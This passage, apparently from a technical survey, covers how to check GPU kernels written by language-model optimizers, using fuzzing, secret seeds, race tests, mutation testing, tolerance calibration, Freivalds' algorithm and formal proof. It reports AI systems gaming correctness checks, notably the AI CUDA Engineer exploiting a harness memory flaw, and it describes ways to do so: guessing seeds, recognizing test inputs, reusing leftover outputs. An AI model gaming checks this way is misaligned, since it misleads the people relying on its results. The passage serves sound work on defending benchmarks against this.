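| 8 value distributions, 4 draws each | 289 | 112.0 |
| 8 kinds of boundary value, 4 draws each | 309 | 114.4 |
| Full suite, with other number formats | 692 | 77.7 |

Going from 5 draws to 32 took three and a half times as long and flagged two more kernels. Spending a similar number of runs on varied values flagged over 100 more. Boundary values, which include zeros and extreme magnitudes, did slightly better still. (The full suite costs less than 32 plain draws because testing stops at a kernel's first failure, and most kernels failed.)

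The figure of 692 includes 379 kernels that failed only on 16-bit inputs. The tasks use 32-bit numbers, but the full suite also tries two 16-bit formats, which save memory by giving up precision. Five draws had accepted 362 of these 379 kernels, and 359 of the 362 refused to run on the 16-bit inputs. Their publishers had not guaranteed 16-bit support. Refusing an unsupported format is not a wrong answer, so a harness that rejected these kernels on a 32-bit task would be making false rejections.

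Failures at the kernels' native 32-bit precision are a better measure of what five draws miss. Five draws accepted 548 kernels, and wider testing found such failures in 136 of them (24.8%). These are faults of any origin, not proven exploits, and some are debatable. One kernel computes ReLU correctly but overwrites its own input, which shows only if the input contains negative numbers. Another adds a tiny constant before a division where the reference does not, so their outputs differ for numbers extremely close to zero. The collections are also not a random sample, so 24.8% is not a defect rate for generated kernels in general.

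Fuzzing also covers only the code that runs. One of the 838 candidates, a version of the image-recognition network MobileNetV1, passed all 24 scored tests. The published program contained a custom kernel but never called it, using PyTorch's own layers instead. When Li and colleagues connected the kernel, it returned an output of the wrong shape and the next layer stopped with an error.

### Generating shapes and values

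Randomly chosen array shapes must still be compatible with each other. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes gpuemu, a fuzzer that ensures this with a schema for each operation. For matrix multiplication, the schema gives the first matrix M rows and K columns, and the second K rows and N columns. The fuzzer picks values for M, K and N from lists that mix ordinary and awkward sizes, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1025, and then builds both matrices.

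Awkward sizes matter because kernels process data in blocks, usually sized to a power of two, and must pad the last block if the data don't fill it. A softmax kernel should pad with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. One of Sarkar's faulty kernels pads with zero, whose exponential is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the right answer is 1/3 for each, but the faulty kernel includes the padding in the total and returns 1/4. A row of 256 needs no padding, so the fault doesn't affect the result. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system in which an agent repeatedly rewrites a kernel, tests sizes such as 1,023 and 4,097 for this reason.

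Designers choose values in several ways:

- Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, a benchmark of 722 kernels, cycle through uniform, normal and lognormal distributions.
- *KernelBenchX* (2026) adds a mode in which about one value in 1,000 is an outlier, multiplied by 50.
- *AutoKernel* fits the values to the operation, for example rows of large identical numbers for softmax and almost constant data for normalization.
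- The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab added a mixture of distributions to KernelBench, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones, but users have to switch it on.

Special values should supplement ordinary random data. Du and colleagues found 90 faults that only dense random inputs exposed. When an array is mostly zeros, a kernel that reads the wrong position usually reads another zero and still produces the right answer.

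A generator can also produce inputs that a correct kernel need not handle. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) notes that fuzzing a kernel in isolation raises false alarms, because the surrounding program may rule out some input combinations before the kernel runs. Budanaz and colleagues let each task specify its valid inputs, such as matrices with a particular mathematical property. They also repaired the inputs of 201 of the 494 kernels they took from older benchmarks.

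Large inputs of mixed sign can make a correct kernel fail the check, because most of the sum cancels while the rounding error remains. When Du and colleagues scaled mixed-sign inputs by 300 in a sum of 4,096 terms, a correct kernel exceeded KernelBench's tolerance. Much larger inputs of a single sign did not cause this failure, because the allowed error grows with the output. The researchers recommend first running a known correct kernel on every proposed input and discarding any input on which it fails.

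### Catching faults without rejecting correct kernels

Sarkar tested gpuemu on 24 small kernels, 15 of them correct and 9 with a deliberate mistake of a kind language models make, such as a missing square root. With about 30 random inputs per kernel and number format, the fuzzer flagged all nine faulty kernels and none of the correct ones. After Sarkar added one more kernel of each kind, it flagged all 10 faulty kernels and passed all 16 correct ones, with the same results on five types of GPU.

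This is a good result on a very small test. Sarkar planted the faults, and most of them produce wrong results on almost any input. Sarkar reports that a conventional check at one fixed shape accepts the nine original faulty kernels. But Li and colleagues later ran eleven sets of tests on an adapted version of the larger collection, and every set, including one of just five random draws with a loose tolerance, caught all ten faults. The collection therefore can't show that fuzzing is better than simpler testing.

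*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compared ways of generating inputs on the same 26 kernels, with eight runs per kernel. The table gives shares of the 80 runs on faulty kernels and the 128 runs on correct ones.

| Inputs | Runs that exposed a faulty kernel | Runs that flagged a correct kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular shapes only (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed shapes | 71% | 0% |
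| Boundary shapes only (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| 5% of values replaced by zero, infinity or an invalid number | 94% | 73% |
| Adversarial values | 99% | 94% |

The 78% for boundary shapes is a detection rate per run, not the share of faulty kernels caught, and a harness can run each kernel many times. One faulty attention kernel failed in only a quarter of its boundary-shape runs. By the formula above, a fault with e = 0.25 goes undetected in eight draws 10% of the time and in 16 draws 1% of the time. Regular shapes never exposed the padding faults in two softmax kernels, and more runs with those shapes would not have helped. Mixed shapes exposed the attention kernel in half the runs, more often than boundary shapes did, so small sizes should not replace large ones.

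Adversarial values include infinities and invalid numbers (NaN, the result of operations such as 0/0). A correct kernel that receives an invalid number often has to return one. Sarkar's check counted any invalid number in the output as a failure, even when the reference returned the same one, which caused the many false alarms. The check could instead require invalid numbers in the same places in both outputs. Sarkar proposes accepting such matches but did not rerun the experiment, so the detection rate with this fix is unknown.

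The repair may not be enough. In tests by Li and colleagues, boundary values and the full suite each flagged 7 of the 16 supposedly correct kernels. All of the full suite's alarms came from inputs close to the largest number the format can hold. Six were mismatches in the positions of invalid numbers, and eight were ordinary values outside the tolerance. Nobody has established whether those kernels are faulty near the limit or the inputs are unreasonable.

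Du and colleagues report 107 false rejections from a fuzzer they reconstructed from *The Correctness Illusion*. Their version drew magnitudes across six powers of ten, but the default in Sarkar's second paper is uniform between −10 and 10. The 107 rejections are therefore evidence against very wide input ranges, not against gpuemu as Sarkar ran it.

### Seeds that the optimizer can't guess

Computers produce random inputs from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. Seeds make failures repeatable, which developers need to fix them, but they can also let an optimizer predict the tests. If a harness uses the time of day in seconds as its seed, there are only 86,400 possibilities, and an optimizer that has seen one test input can try them until one reproduces it. A long seed from the operating system's cryptographic random source prevents this, provided the optimizer can't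 read it from memory or a log.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of agent runs on 15 benchmarks. Their paper, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, lists predictable generators among the openings for cheating. It also cites a report from the builders of another benchmark, EdgeBench, that agents overfitted to seeds the judge reused.

HPCAgent-Bench generates test inputs from two secret seeds. An agent can request scores on inputs from the first seed while it works, but its final grade uses inputs from the second. Budanaz and colleagues recommend allowing unlimited score requests but only one final submission. They also time each kernel on several inputs of different sizes, which makes it harder to write one that is correct on all inputs but fast only on the timed input.

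The program that passes the test must be the same one that is submitted. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a self-improving kernel search that repeats its robustness check with 16 seeds on the exact bytes it is about to submit. Ordinary code checks the kernels during the search, so the search does not rely on an agent's claim that its kernel is sound.

### Repeated runs

The formula assumes that a candidate is either always right or always wrong on a given input, but some kernels are right on one run and wrong on the next. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if two of them use the same memory without waiting for each other, the result can depend on which gets there first. This is called a race. Kernels prevent races with barriers, which are instructions that make threads wait. Barriers take time, so an optimizer can make a kernel faster by removing them.

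The simplest test is to run the candidate several times on the same input and check that the results are bitwise identical. *AutoKernel* does this with three runs. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues compare all of the kernel's memory after each run and delay selected threads to make rare execution orders more likely.

To measure how well this works, the researchers had an agent insert synchronization faults into kernels, which gave 143 usable faulty versions. Their tester flagged 92 (64%), and repetition without the delays would have caught 90 of those. Of the 51 misses, 3 were in code that never runs and 28 were races that never change the final answer. In the other 20, the conflicting threads belonged to the same group of 32 threads that advance together, and the tool cannot delay one thread in such a group relative to another. The delays were more useful on very large kernels, where two of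 the four problems they found appeared only with delays.

This test rejects correct kernels that add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Only one of the 100 kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote added numbers this way. Testing a kernel took a median of 88 seconds.

### Testing the tests

Ten planted faults are too few to compare test suites. Mutation testing produces thousands by making one small change at a time to a correct program, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Each changed program is a mutant, and the suite's score is the share of mutants it catches.

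Du and colleagues applied mutation testing to KernelBench. They started from correct kernels for 188 tasks and generated 10,303 mutants with fixed rules. Some mutants did not compile and others behaved exactly like the original, so the researchers counted only the 7,384 for which they had an input that the mutant failed and the correct kernel passed. KernelBench's five random input draws missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9%, and the rate varied greatly with the kind of fault.

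| Kind of fault | Example | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Plus becomes minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes swapped | 14.4% |
| Meaning of the operation | Ties broken differently | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Leftover elements dropped | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Barrier removed | 27.8% |
| Precision | Running total kept in 16 bits | 78.6% |

The average probably understates the danger from an optimizer. The check catches most faults like a plus turned into a minus, which save no time, but it more often misses several kinds of change that could make a kernel faster. It missed 29% of the mutants that lacked a barrier, 25% of those that skipped the last row of a sum, and 92% of those that stored results in 16 bits, whose errors mostly fell within the tolerance.

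Li and colleagues made their own mutants from 90 kernels and found a similar miss rate. Five random draws missed 77 (12.5%) of the 616 mutants confirmed to differ from the original. Specially structured values exposed 69 of those 77, while further random draws exposed five. Another 450 mutants remain unresolved, so the true rate could be higher.

Mutation scores also show which repairs to a check are worth making. Du and colleagues found that KernelBench-Verified raised detection by 8.5 percentage points, with 4.0 coming from its four hidden input distributions and 4.5 from its tighter tolerance. Those distributions only rescale the input values, so adding more of the same kind would not expose a fault that depends on shape.

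Choosing inputs by which mutants they caught worked much better. Du and colleagues caught 98.0% of the mutants with the best two inputs for each task, usually one ordinary random array and one aimed at a particular weakness. When they chose the inputs using half the mutants and tested them on the other half, the inputs caught 94.8%, compared with 82.9% for five random draws.

These scores compare test suites and do not estimate exploit rates, because a mutant has only one small change in a plainly written kernel, while an exploit can be a whole branch of code that recognizes the test inputs.

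### Choosing tests from the candidate's code

A harness can also scan the candidate and pick the tests most likely to break it. KernelMutate searches the source for places where known kinds of fault could occur, such as array indices or boundary conditions. For each kind, it ranks tests by how often they exposed faults of that kind in mutants. It assigns up to about 70% of the planned runs to the highest-ranked tests and the rest to general ones.

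This guided plan flagged the same 692 kernels as the full suite at 26.1% lower cost, and it wrongly flagged 2 of the 16 correct gpuemu kernels, compared with 7 for the full suite. Its evidence was weaker for 16 kernels that five draws had accepted, because it found only a 16-bit failure where the full suite found a native 32-bit one. Separate suites of boundary values and 16-bit inputs together flagged the same 692 kernels, so the result doesn't show that reading the source finds faults that simpler tests miss.

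Language models can also write the tests. Du and colleagues asked a model to catch 1,154 mutants that had survived all the official inputs. When told only that tests may miss subtle bugs, the model wrote inputs that caught 42.9%, compared with 21.6% for random fuzzing. When told which kinds of fault usually escape and what range of magnitudes is safe, it caught 61.0%, though it also had more attempts per task. When shown ten actual mutants, it caught a lower share, 57.3%, because it fitted its inputs too closely to those ten.

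## Comparison with a reference implementation

A fuzzer can produce thousands of inputs, but the harness also needs the correct output for each one, and there are too many to write by hand. Differential testing gets these outputs from a second program, the reference. The harness runs both programs on the same input and treats any disagreement beyond a set tolerance as a fault, as KernelBench does when it compares a candidate with PyTorch. How well this works depends on the tolerance and on whether the reference's output distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones.

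### From compilers to rewritten programs

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes using the method to test C compilers at the computer maker Digital. A randomly generated C program can contain a long tangle of operators, and a person can work out what it should print only by repeating the computer's steps by hand. McKeeman instead fed each program to several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. If one version's output differed, the compiler that produced it might have a bug. This takes machine time but saves human effort, because good compilers seldom disagree and engineers had to look at only a few of the generated programs.

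Some disagreements are harmless. The C standard leaves certain behavior open, so two correct compilers can differ. Whenever outputs differed, McKeeman's system generated the same program again with a check inside each arithmetic operation, and discarded the program if it broke the standard. The system also used an early form of tolerance, printing floating-point numbers to only a few significant digits to ignore differences in rounding.

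Csmith, a 2011 generator of random C programs, took the method much further, exposing hundreds of compiler bugs, according to *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (Italiano and Cummins, 2025). It has more than 40,000 lines of handwritten code, partly because every program it generates must have a well-defined result.

In program optimization, the original program is the reference and every disagreement counts against the candidate, whereas in compiler testing the suspect is whichever compiler disagrees with the others. *Introducing DIFFER, a new tool for testing and validating transformed programs* describes a tool that the security company Trail of Bits built for comparing a program with its original. DIFFER runs the original and an altered version on the same inputs and compares the return codes, text and files they produce. Users can mark some differences, such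 as timestamps, as harmless. Trail of Bits tried DIFFER on 90 programs from which automatic tools had removed unneeded features, and found that 25 (28%) crashed or gave wrong output in features that should have been kept.

Differential testing is strongest when separate teams wrote the two programs, because the teams are less likely to have made the same mistake. An optimizer usually reads the reference's code before it writes the candidate, and its reward depends on matching the reference's output. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it was for the compilers McKeeman tested.

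### What ordinary tests missed

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) measured how much differential testing adds to an existing test suite. The study used 364 Python problems with reference solutions from three standard collections. Six language models rewrote each solution twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler. The models had instructions to return the code unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely. A fuzzer then generated 1,000 or 2,000 valid inputs per problem, and any difference in output counted as a change in behavior.

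Of the 4,368 rewrites, 3,538 compiled and finished in time, and 933 of those changed behavior. The share that did so ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Of the 933, 202 (21.7%) passed every test that came with the problem, so a harness that relied on those tests would have accepted a wrong program for about one in 18 of the 3,538 rewrites. Having more tests did not help much. APPS has 21 tests per problem and MBPP only three, but the APPS tests missed a slightly larger share.

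These were mostly ordinary mistakes, I would guess from the design, since each model made one attempt and earned nothing for speed.

All six models are well behind current ones, so the range of 19% to 35% is weak evidence about today's models. The comparison may also count some correct programs as wrong, because some programming problems have several right answers and the fuzzer accepted only the reference's.

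### One comparison, step by step

Python programs like these usually return exact values. Comparing two GPU kernels takes more care, and a sound harness goes through these steps:

1. It draws an input and gives each program its own copy. A candidate that overwrites its input then can't change what the reference receives.
2. It puts both programs in the same state, with the same network weights and the same random seed. Some recurrent networks in KernelBench kept a hidden state from one call to the next. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab rewrote them to take that state as an input and return it as an output, so that the harness can control it and compare it.
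3. It runs the reference and stores the result out of the candidate's reach.
4. It runs the candidate and waits for the processor to finish.
5. It compares the shape and number format of the two outputs. Many comparison functions stretch a smaller array to fit a larger one, so without this step a single number could match a whole array of equal values.
6. It checks that invalid numbers (NaN) and infinities appear in the same places, and then compares the remaining values within a tolerance.
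7. It compares the candidate's copy of the input with the original, to catch side effects.

The wording of the test in step 6 matters because comparing NaN with the tolerance always gives false. If the harness rejects a candidate only when the difference exceeds the tolerance, it will accept an output full of NaN. Requiring the difference to be within the tolerance makes the harness reject that output.

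### What a tolerance lets through

PyTorch's standard comparison function accepts a candidate's value c in place of the reference's value r if

|r − c| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most for values near zero, and the relative tolerance, rtol, for large ones. Accounts of KernelBench's original setting differ. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes an absolute tolerance of 0.01, while Sarkar's *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) gives an atol of 0.00001 and an rtol of 0.01. If the right answer is 100, the first setting allows an error of 0.01 and the second an error of about 1. If the right answer is 0.001, the first allows an error ten times as large as the answer, so a kernel that returns zero passes, while the second allows an error of only 0.00002.

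A relative tolerance of 1% can accept a kernel that skips most of its work. Suppose the task is to average about a million (2^20) random numbers between 0 and 1. The answer is close to 0.5, so Sarkar's version of the rule allows an error of about 0.005. A kernel that averages only the first half of the numbers is typically off by 0.0003, so it passes practically every time. A kernel that reads only 80,000 numbers (8%) has a typical error of 0.001 and would fail on fewer than one in a million random inputs.

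With atol and rtol both at 0.00001, the allowed error falls to 0.000015. The kernel that reads half the numbers now passes only about 4% of draws, so five draws would almost certainly expose it. A correct kernel that adds the numbers in pairs needs 20 rounds of addition. Each round has a relative rounding error of at most about 0.00000006, so the kernel stays well inside the limit.

Loose tolerances also let lower-precision work pass. Rounding a number to the most common 16-bit format changes it by at most 0.05%, and rounding it to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range, by at most 0.4%. Both errors are within a 1% tolerance. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found that KernelBench's random draws missed 92% of the mutants that stored their results in 16 bits. Storing results in 16 bits halves the data a kernel writes, which alone can make it faster. Whether such a kernel is an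 exploit depends on the required precision, which the task description should state.

The right tolerance also depends on what the kernel is for. METR points out that engineers who use kernels also judge them by the whole model's performance and training stability, which comparing single outputs doesn't measure.

### Calibrating the tolerance

Rounding errors differ between operations. ReLU involves no rounding, while a matrix product adds up thousands of terms, each with its own error. A single tolerance for a whole benchmark will therefore be too loose for some operations and too tight for others.

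Sarkar set a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and number format by measuring the errors of correct kernels. The harness recorded the largest output error in each test case, and Sarkar multiplied the 95th percentile of those errors by 1.5. The resulting tolerances were far tighter than the hand-picked ones that Sarkar's own fuzzer, gpuemu, had used.

| Operation and format | Hand-picked tolerance | Calibrated tolerance | Times tighter |
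| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, 16-bit | 0.05 | 0.000023 | 2,184 |
| Softmax, 16-bit | 0.02 | 0.000023 | 874 |
| Matrix multiplication, 32-bit | 0.05 | 0.00092 | 55 |
| Layer normalization, 32-bit | 0.0001 | 0.000014 | 7 |

In 2,467 test cases on seven kernels with planted faults, the calibrated tolerances raised the share that exposed the fault from 73.2% to 82.4%. Most of the gain came from softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row. For one of them in 16-bit format, detection rose from 28% to 66%. Detection improved little for kernels that were wrong on nearly every input, because the old tolerances already caught them.

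False rejections rose from 0 to 20 of the 1,882 cases run on correct kernels, or 1.1% of cases. A harness normally requires a kernel to pass every case. The failures cluster in a few operations, so most correct kernels would pass and a few would fail often. If the failures were spread evenly, a correct kernel would have a 27% chance of failing at least one of 30 cases. Sarkar calibrated and tested on the same runs, all on one GPU model, so the rate could be higher on new kernels and other hardware.

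The tolerance of 0.000023 for 16-bit attention, for example, is too strict for larger outputs. Numbers in that format are at least 0.00003 apart once they reach 1/32, so outputs of that size or more must match the reference exactly. A correct kernel that rounds one of them the other way would fail. Sarkar suggests adding a relative term, which would let the tolerance grow with the output. The tolerance could also be calculated from the operation. For a matrix product, the rounding error grows at most in proportion to K × ε, where K is the number of terms in each sum and ε is the rounding error of a single step.

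Calibration also requires a reference that is more accurate than the kernels under test. If the reference is computed in 32 bits, it has rounding errors too, and the harness may reject a candidate for being closer to the true answer. Sarkar's harness computes the reference in double precision (64 bits), then rounds the result to the format under test. Double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, compared with about seven for 32 bits, so nearly all the remaining difference is the candidate's error. Double precision is slower, but the harness needs only one double-precision run per input.

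### References that accept almost anything

Changing the tolerance doesn't help when the correct output hardly depends on the input. In February 2025, METR removed 45 of the 250 KernelBench tasks before testing models on the rest. Some had outputs that always stayed between −0.01 and 0.01, so a kernel that returned zeros could pass. Others reduced to a constant, such as the mean of a softmax.

In a third group of tasks, the output approaches a known value as the input grows, which happens with averages and loss functions. For example, the mean squared difference between two arrays of about half a million standard normal values is always close to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.004. At a relative tolerance of 1%, a kernel that ignores both arrays and returns 2 would fail less than once in a million draws. METR repaired some of these tasks by also randomizing the spread of the input values,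 so that the answer changes from draw to draw and a fixed constant fails. A kernel that reads half of each array and estimates the rest would still pass at 1%, so such tasks also need a tighter tolerance.

The Stanford lab kept more of the tasks that METR had flagged. It replaced a task only when no repair was possible, and it left unusual operations in place if they reflected real use. Most of its repairs changed the order or scale of operations so that the output varied with the input again.

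A reference can also leak its answer to the candidate. After the reference runs, its output may remain in the GPU's memory even though the harness has released that memory for reuse. If the candidate then allocates an output array of the same size, it may receive the same block and return the correct answer without writing anything to it. METR found one result that was far too fast and attributed it to this kind of reuse.

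A harness can run the candidate before the reference, so that no answer to the current input exists yet. Answers left over from earlier inputs will be wrong as long as the task's output varies. The harness can also fill free memory with invalid numbers before each candidate runs, so that a kernel that computes nothing returns them. Running the reference in a separate process gives stronger protection.

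### The AI CUDA Engineer

Six days after METR's report, on February 20, 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system whose evaluation had several of these flaws. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then evolve faster versions. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported a median speedup of 1.34 across all 250 KernelBench tasks. But the company emphasized the largest gains. Lange and colleagues highlighted speedups of up to 381 times on the project page, and the company cited gains of 10 to 100 times on common operations. A few absurd results barely change a median, so it could not reveal problems among the largest speedups, where exploits are concentrated.

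*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that Sakana AI already knew the AI CUDA Engineer could cheat, having thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. After the launch, outside analysts could not confirm the published speedups. By February 24 the company had issued a statement admitting that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the harness, which sometimes let it escape the correctness check, and that it could also exploit the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologized, said it had strengthened the harness, and promised a revised paper.

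Lange, Sun and colleagues published that paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, later in 2025. They ran a newer version of the system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

Exploits explain only part of that difference. The researchers flagged more than 80 of the 200 tasks, most of them only because a language model judged the PyTorch code inefficient. In one, the PyTorch code expands a list of numbers into a large diagonal matrix and then does a full matrix multiplication. The system's kernel multiplied each row of the other matrix directly by the corresponding number and ran 51 times as fast. This is a legitimate optimization that gives the right answer on every input.

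The other example in the paper is a 124-fold speedup on a task that applies softmax to a single value, then applies tanh and multiplies by a constant. The softmax of a single value is always 1, so the kernel used 1 directly. Its source code still contains the slow convolution from earlier in the task, but nothing uses the result. Lange and colleagues present both kernels as cheating. Both match the reference on every valid input, so comparing outputs could not have rejected either one, and only a better task would have prevented the false speedups.

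Their new harness tests each kernel on several input sizes, weight initializations and random seeds, with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.00001. The harness would catch the kernels that skip part of an average, but its tolerances may be too strict for long sums. Sarkar's calibrated tolerance for 32-bit matrix multiplication was about 90 times larger, and the relative tolerance makes up the difference only when the outputs are large.

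### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

The reference can be the most expensive part of the check. To verify the product of two 4096 × 4096 matrices, it repeats all 137 billion operations. Freivalds' algorithm, which the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, avoids this. Given n × n matrices A and B and a candidate's answer C, the harness does the following:

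1. It picks a random vector r whose n entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. It computes Br, and then A(Br).
3. It computes Cr.
4. It accepts C if A(Br) = Cr.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about 2n² operations, so the three multiplications take 6n². For n = 4096 that is about 100 million operations, roughly 1,400 times fewer than the full product.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the candidate returns C, with 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the harness rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the harness misses the error. Of the four possible vectors, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

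The harness misses an error with probability at most 1/2 in each trial. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. Fix every entry of r except the one in position j. Switching that entry from 0 to 1 changes row i of Dr by exactly d, so at most one of the two choices can make the row zero and let the error pass. After k independent trials, the probability of missing the error is at most 2^−k. Twenty trials bring it below one in a million and still take about 68 times less computation than the multiplication.

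This bound holds for every wrong C, however the optimizer arrived at it, provided the harness draws r after the candidate has returned its answer. It covers only the matrices A and B that the harness used, so a kernel that recognizes the test inputs can return the right product for them and a wrong one elsewhere. But the check takes little enough compute to run on every product the kernel computes in everyday use, where it would catch such a kernel at its first wrong answer.

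All of this assumes exact arithmetic. In floating point, A(Br) and Cr almost never agree exactly, even if the kernel is correct, so the harness has to accept differences up to some tolerance τ. Errors that stay below τ for every r will pass any number of trials, but the check still gives a weaker guarantee for larger errors. If the harness does its own three multiplications in double precision, its rounding errors are negligible. Switching one entry of r still changes the row by d, so if |d| is greater than 2τ, the two results can't both lie between −τ and τ, and each trial catches the error with probability at least one half.

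Choosing τ is difficult because it has to cover the rounding errors of a whole row at once. Suppose the entries of A and B are random numbers between 0 and 1, with n = 4096. Each entry of the product is about 1,024, and in 32-bit arithmetic the K × ε bound allows it a rounding error of up to 0.25. Multiplying by r adds up about half the entries in a row, so their rounding errors can total about 512 in the worst case. A harness that sets τ to 512 never rejects a correct kernel for rounding, but it is guaranteed a one-half chance of catching a wrong entry only when that entry is off by more than 1,024, about the size of the entry itself.

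Actual rounding errors are much smaller and partly cancel, so a tolerance calibrated on correct kernels can be far tighter. The detection guarantee then applies to much smaller errors, but the harness may reject a correct kernel whose rounding errors happen to add up, and this risk grows with every extra trial.

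## Checking every input by enumeration or proof

Hidden tests and fuzzing leave most inputs unchecked. If a check covers every input and compares the candidate with the right specification, then V, the set of accepted programs, contains only correct programs. Any program the optimizer selects from V is therefore correct, however long it searches.

The most direct way to check every input is enumeration, or running the candidate on each one. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer testing a billion per second can cover in about four seconds. A function of two such numbers would take 585 years at the same speed, and a GPU kernel often takes millions of numbers. When there are too many inputs to enumerate, covering them all requires a proof. For example, algebra shows that 2x and x + x are equal for every x without testing any values.

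In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol write faster versions of functions in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For each function f, the agent also had to prove that its new version f′ satisfies f(x) = f′(x) for every valid x. It produced faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 small functions. The largest speedup, 128,292-fold, came from replacing a loop that adds up numbers with a formula for the total. With a check based on tests, a speedup that large would almost certainly mean cheating, but the proof showed that the loop and the formula give the same total for every valid input.

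### Superoptimizers

A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest program that is equivalent to a given one. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) tried every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until one matched the original. For a function that returns 1, 0 or −1 depending on the sign of a number, it found a version with four instructions, compared with nine from a compiler.

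Massalin's original check was exact. It expressed each program's output as a logical formula over the input bits and compared the formulas. The check could process about 40 programs per second, which limited the search to programs of three instructions. Running each program on a few hand-picked inputs instead raised the rate to 50,000 per second and made it possible to search programs of 12 instructions. Massalin then dropped the exact check, inspected the results by hand and found no wrong programs.

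Tests may have been enough because the optimizer was minimizing program length. A program that recognizes the test inputs needs extra instructions to detect them, which usually makes it longer than a program that works on all inputs. When the optimizer minimizes run time, a special case can save far more time than it adds, as it did for the ReLU kernel.

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, brought back the exact check in a system called STOKE, but used it only on candidates that had already passed the tests. STOKE works as follows:

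1. It makes a random change to the current program, such as replacing or swapping instructions.
2. It runs the new program on 32 test inputs and counts the output bits that differ from the original's. This count, plus an estimate of run time, steers the search.
3. If no bits differ, it asks a theorem prover whether the two programs could ever give different results.
4. If the prover finds an input on which they differ, STOKE adds it to the tests. If the prover shows that no such input exists, the program counts as correct.

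The tests ran at almost 500,000 per second, while the prover made fewer than 100 comparisons per second. The tests became a reliable filter after only a few failed proofs. On a multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL, STOKE's code was 1.6 times as fast as code from the compiler gcc at full optimization, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version.

Scoring programs by how many output bits are wrong can mislead the search. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so when the task is to round up to the next power of two, a program that always returns zero is only one bit off. STOKE scored that program as almost correct and failed to build the right one from scratch. This wasted search time, but the wrong program could not pass the correctness check.

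The prover also simplified 64-bit multiplication by treating it as an unknown operation that always gives the same result for the same inputs. That isn't enough to prove that x × 2 equals x + x, so the simplification can cause false rejections but not false acceptances. STOKE handled only code without loops.

### Checking each compiler optimization

Translation validation applies the same idea to compilers. Proving a whole compiler correct is very hard, so a validator checks each piece of code after the compiler optimizes it. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) built *Alive2*, a validator for LLVM, the compiler framework used for languages such as C++, Rust and Swift. It translates a function's code before and after optimization into logical formulas, then uses Z3, an automatic solver, to search for an input on which the new version does something the original doesn't allow.

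Alive2 checks a one-way relation called refinement, which allows the new version to differ from the original in some ways. *Alive2 Part 1*, an introduction to the tool, gives the example of signed addition in C, whose result is undefined when it is too large to store. A compiler may replace the undefined result with a definite one, such as wrapping around to negative numbers. The reverse change would be wrong, because a program could have relied on the definite result.

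One bug that Alive2 found in LLVM involved the sum a + b + c + d, where each variable is an 8-bit number from −128 to 127. The original code marked every addition as never overflowing that range. LLVM rearranged the sum as (a + c) + (b + d), which takes fewer instructions, but left the marking in place. For the values 100, −100, 100 and −100, the running totals in the original are 0, 100 and 0, but in the new version a + c is 200, which overflows. On ordinary hardware the overflows cancel and the answer is still 0, so comparing outputs would not reveal the bug. It is still dangerous because a later optimization may rely on the incorrect marking.

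Lopes and colleagues reported 47 bugs after running Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite. Fan and Regehr later combined Alive2 with fuzzing. Their tool makes small random changes to a program, runs LLVM's optimizer on the result and uses Alive2 to prove or refute the optimization. It can do this up to about 16,000 times per second. In one 60-second run, it proved 818 optimizations correct and refuted five.

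Alive2 often can't determine whether a change is correct. When Lopes and colleagues compiled the database program SQLite, LLVM changed about 12,200 functions in ways that Alive2 could try to check. Alive2 proved 2,314 of the changes correct (19%) and refuted 38. It ran out of time or memory on 2,202, and another 7,543 used features that it didn't support. It also checks loops only up to a fixed number of iterations. In a test, it caught 29 of 36 known bugs, and one that it missed appears only after about 65,000 iterations.

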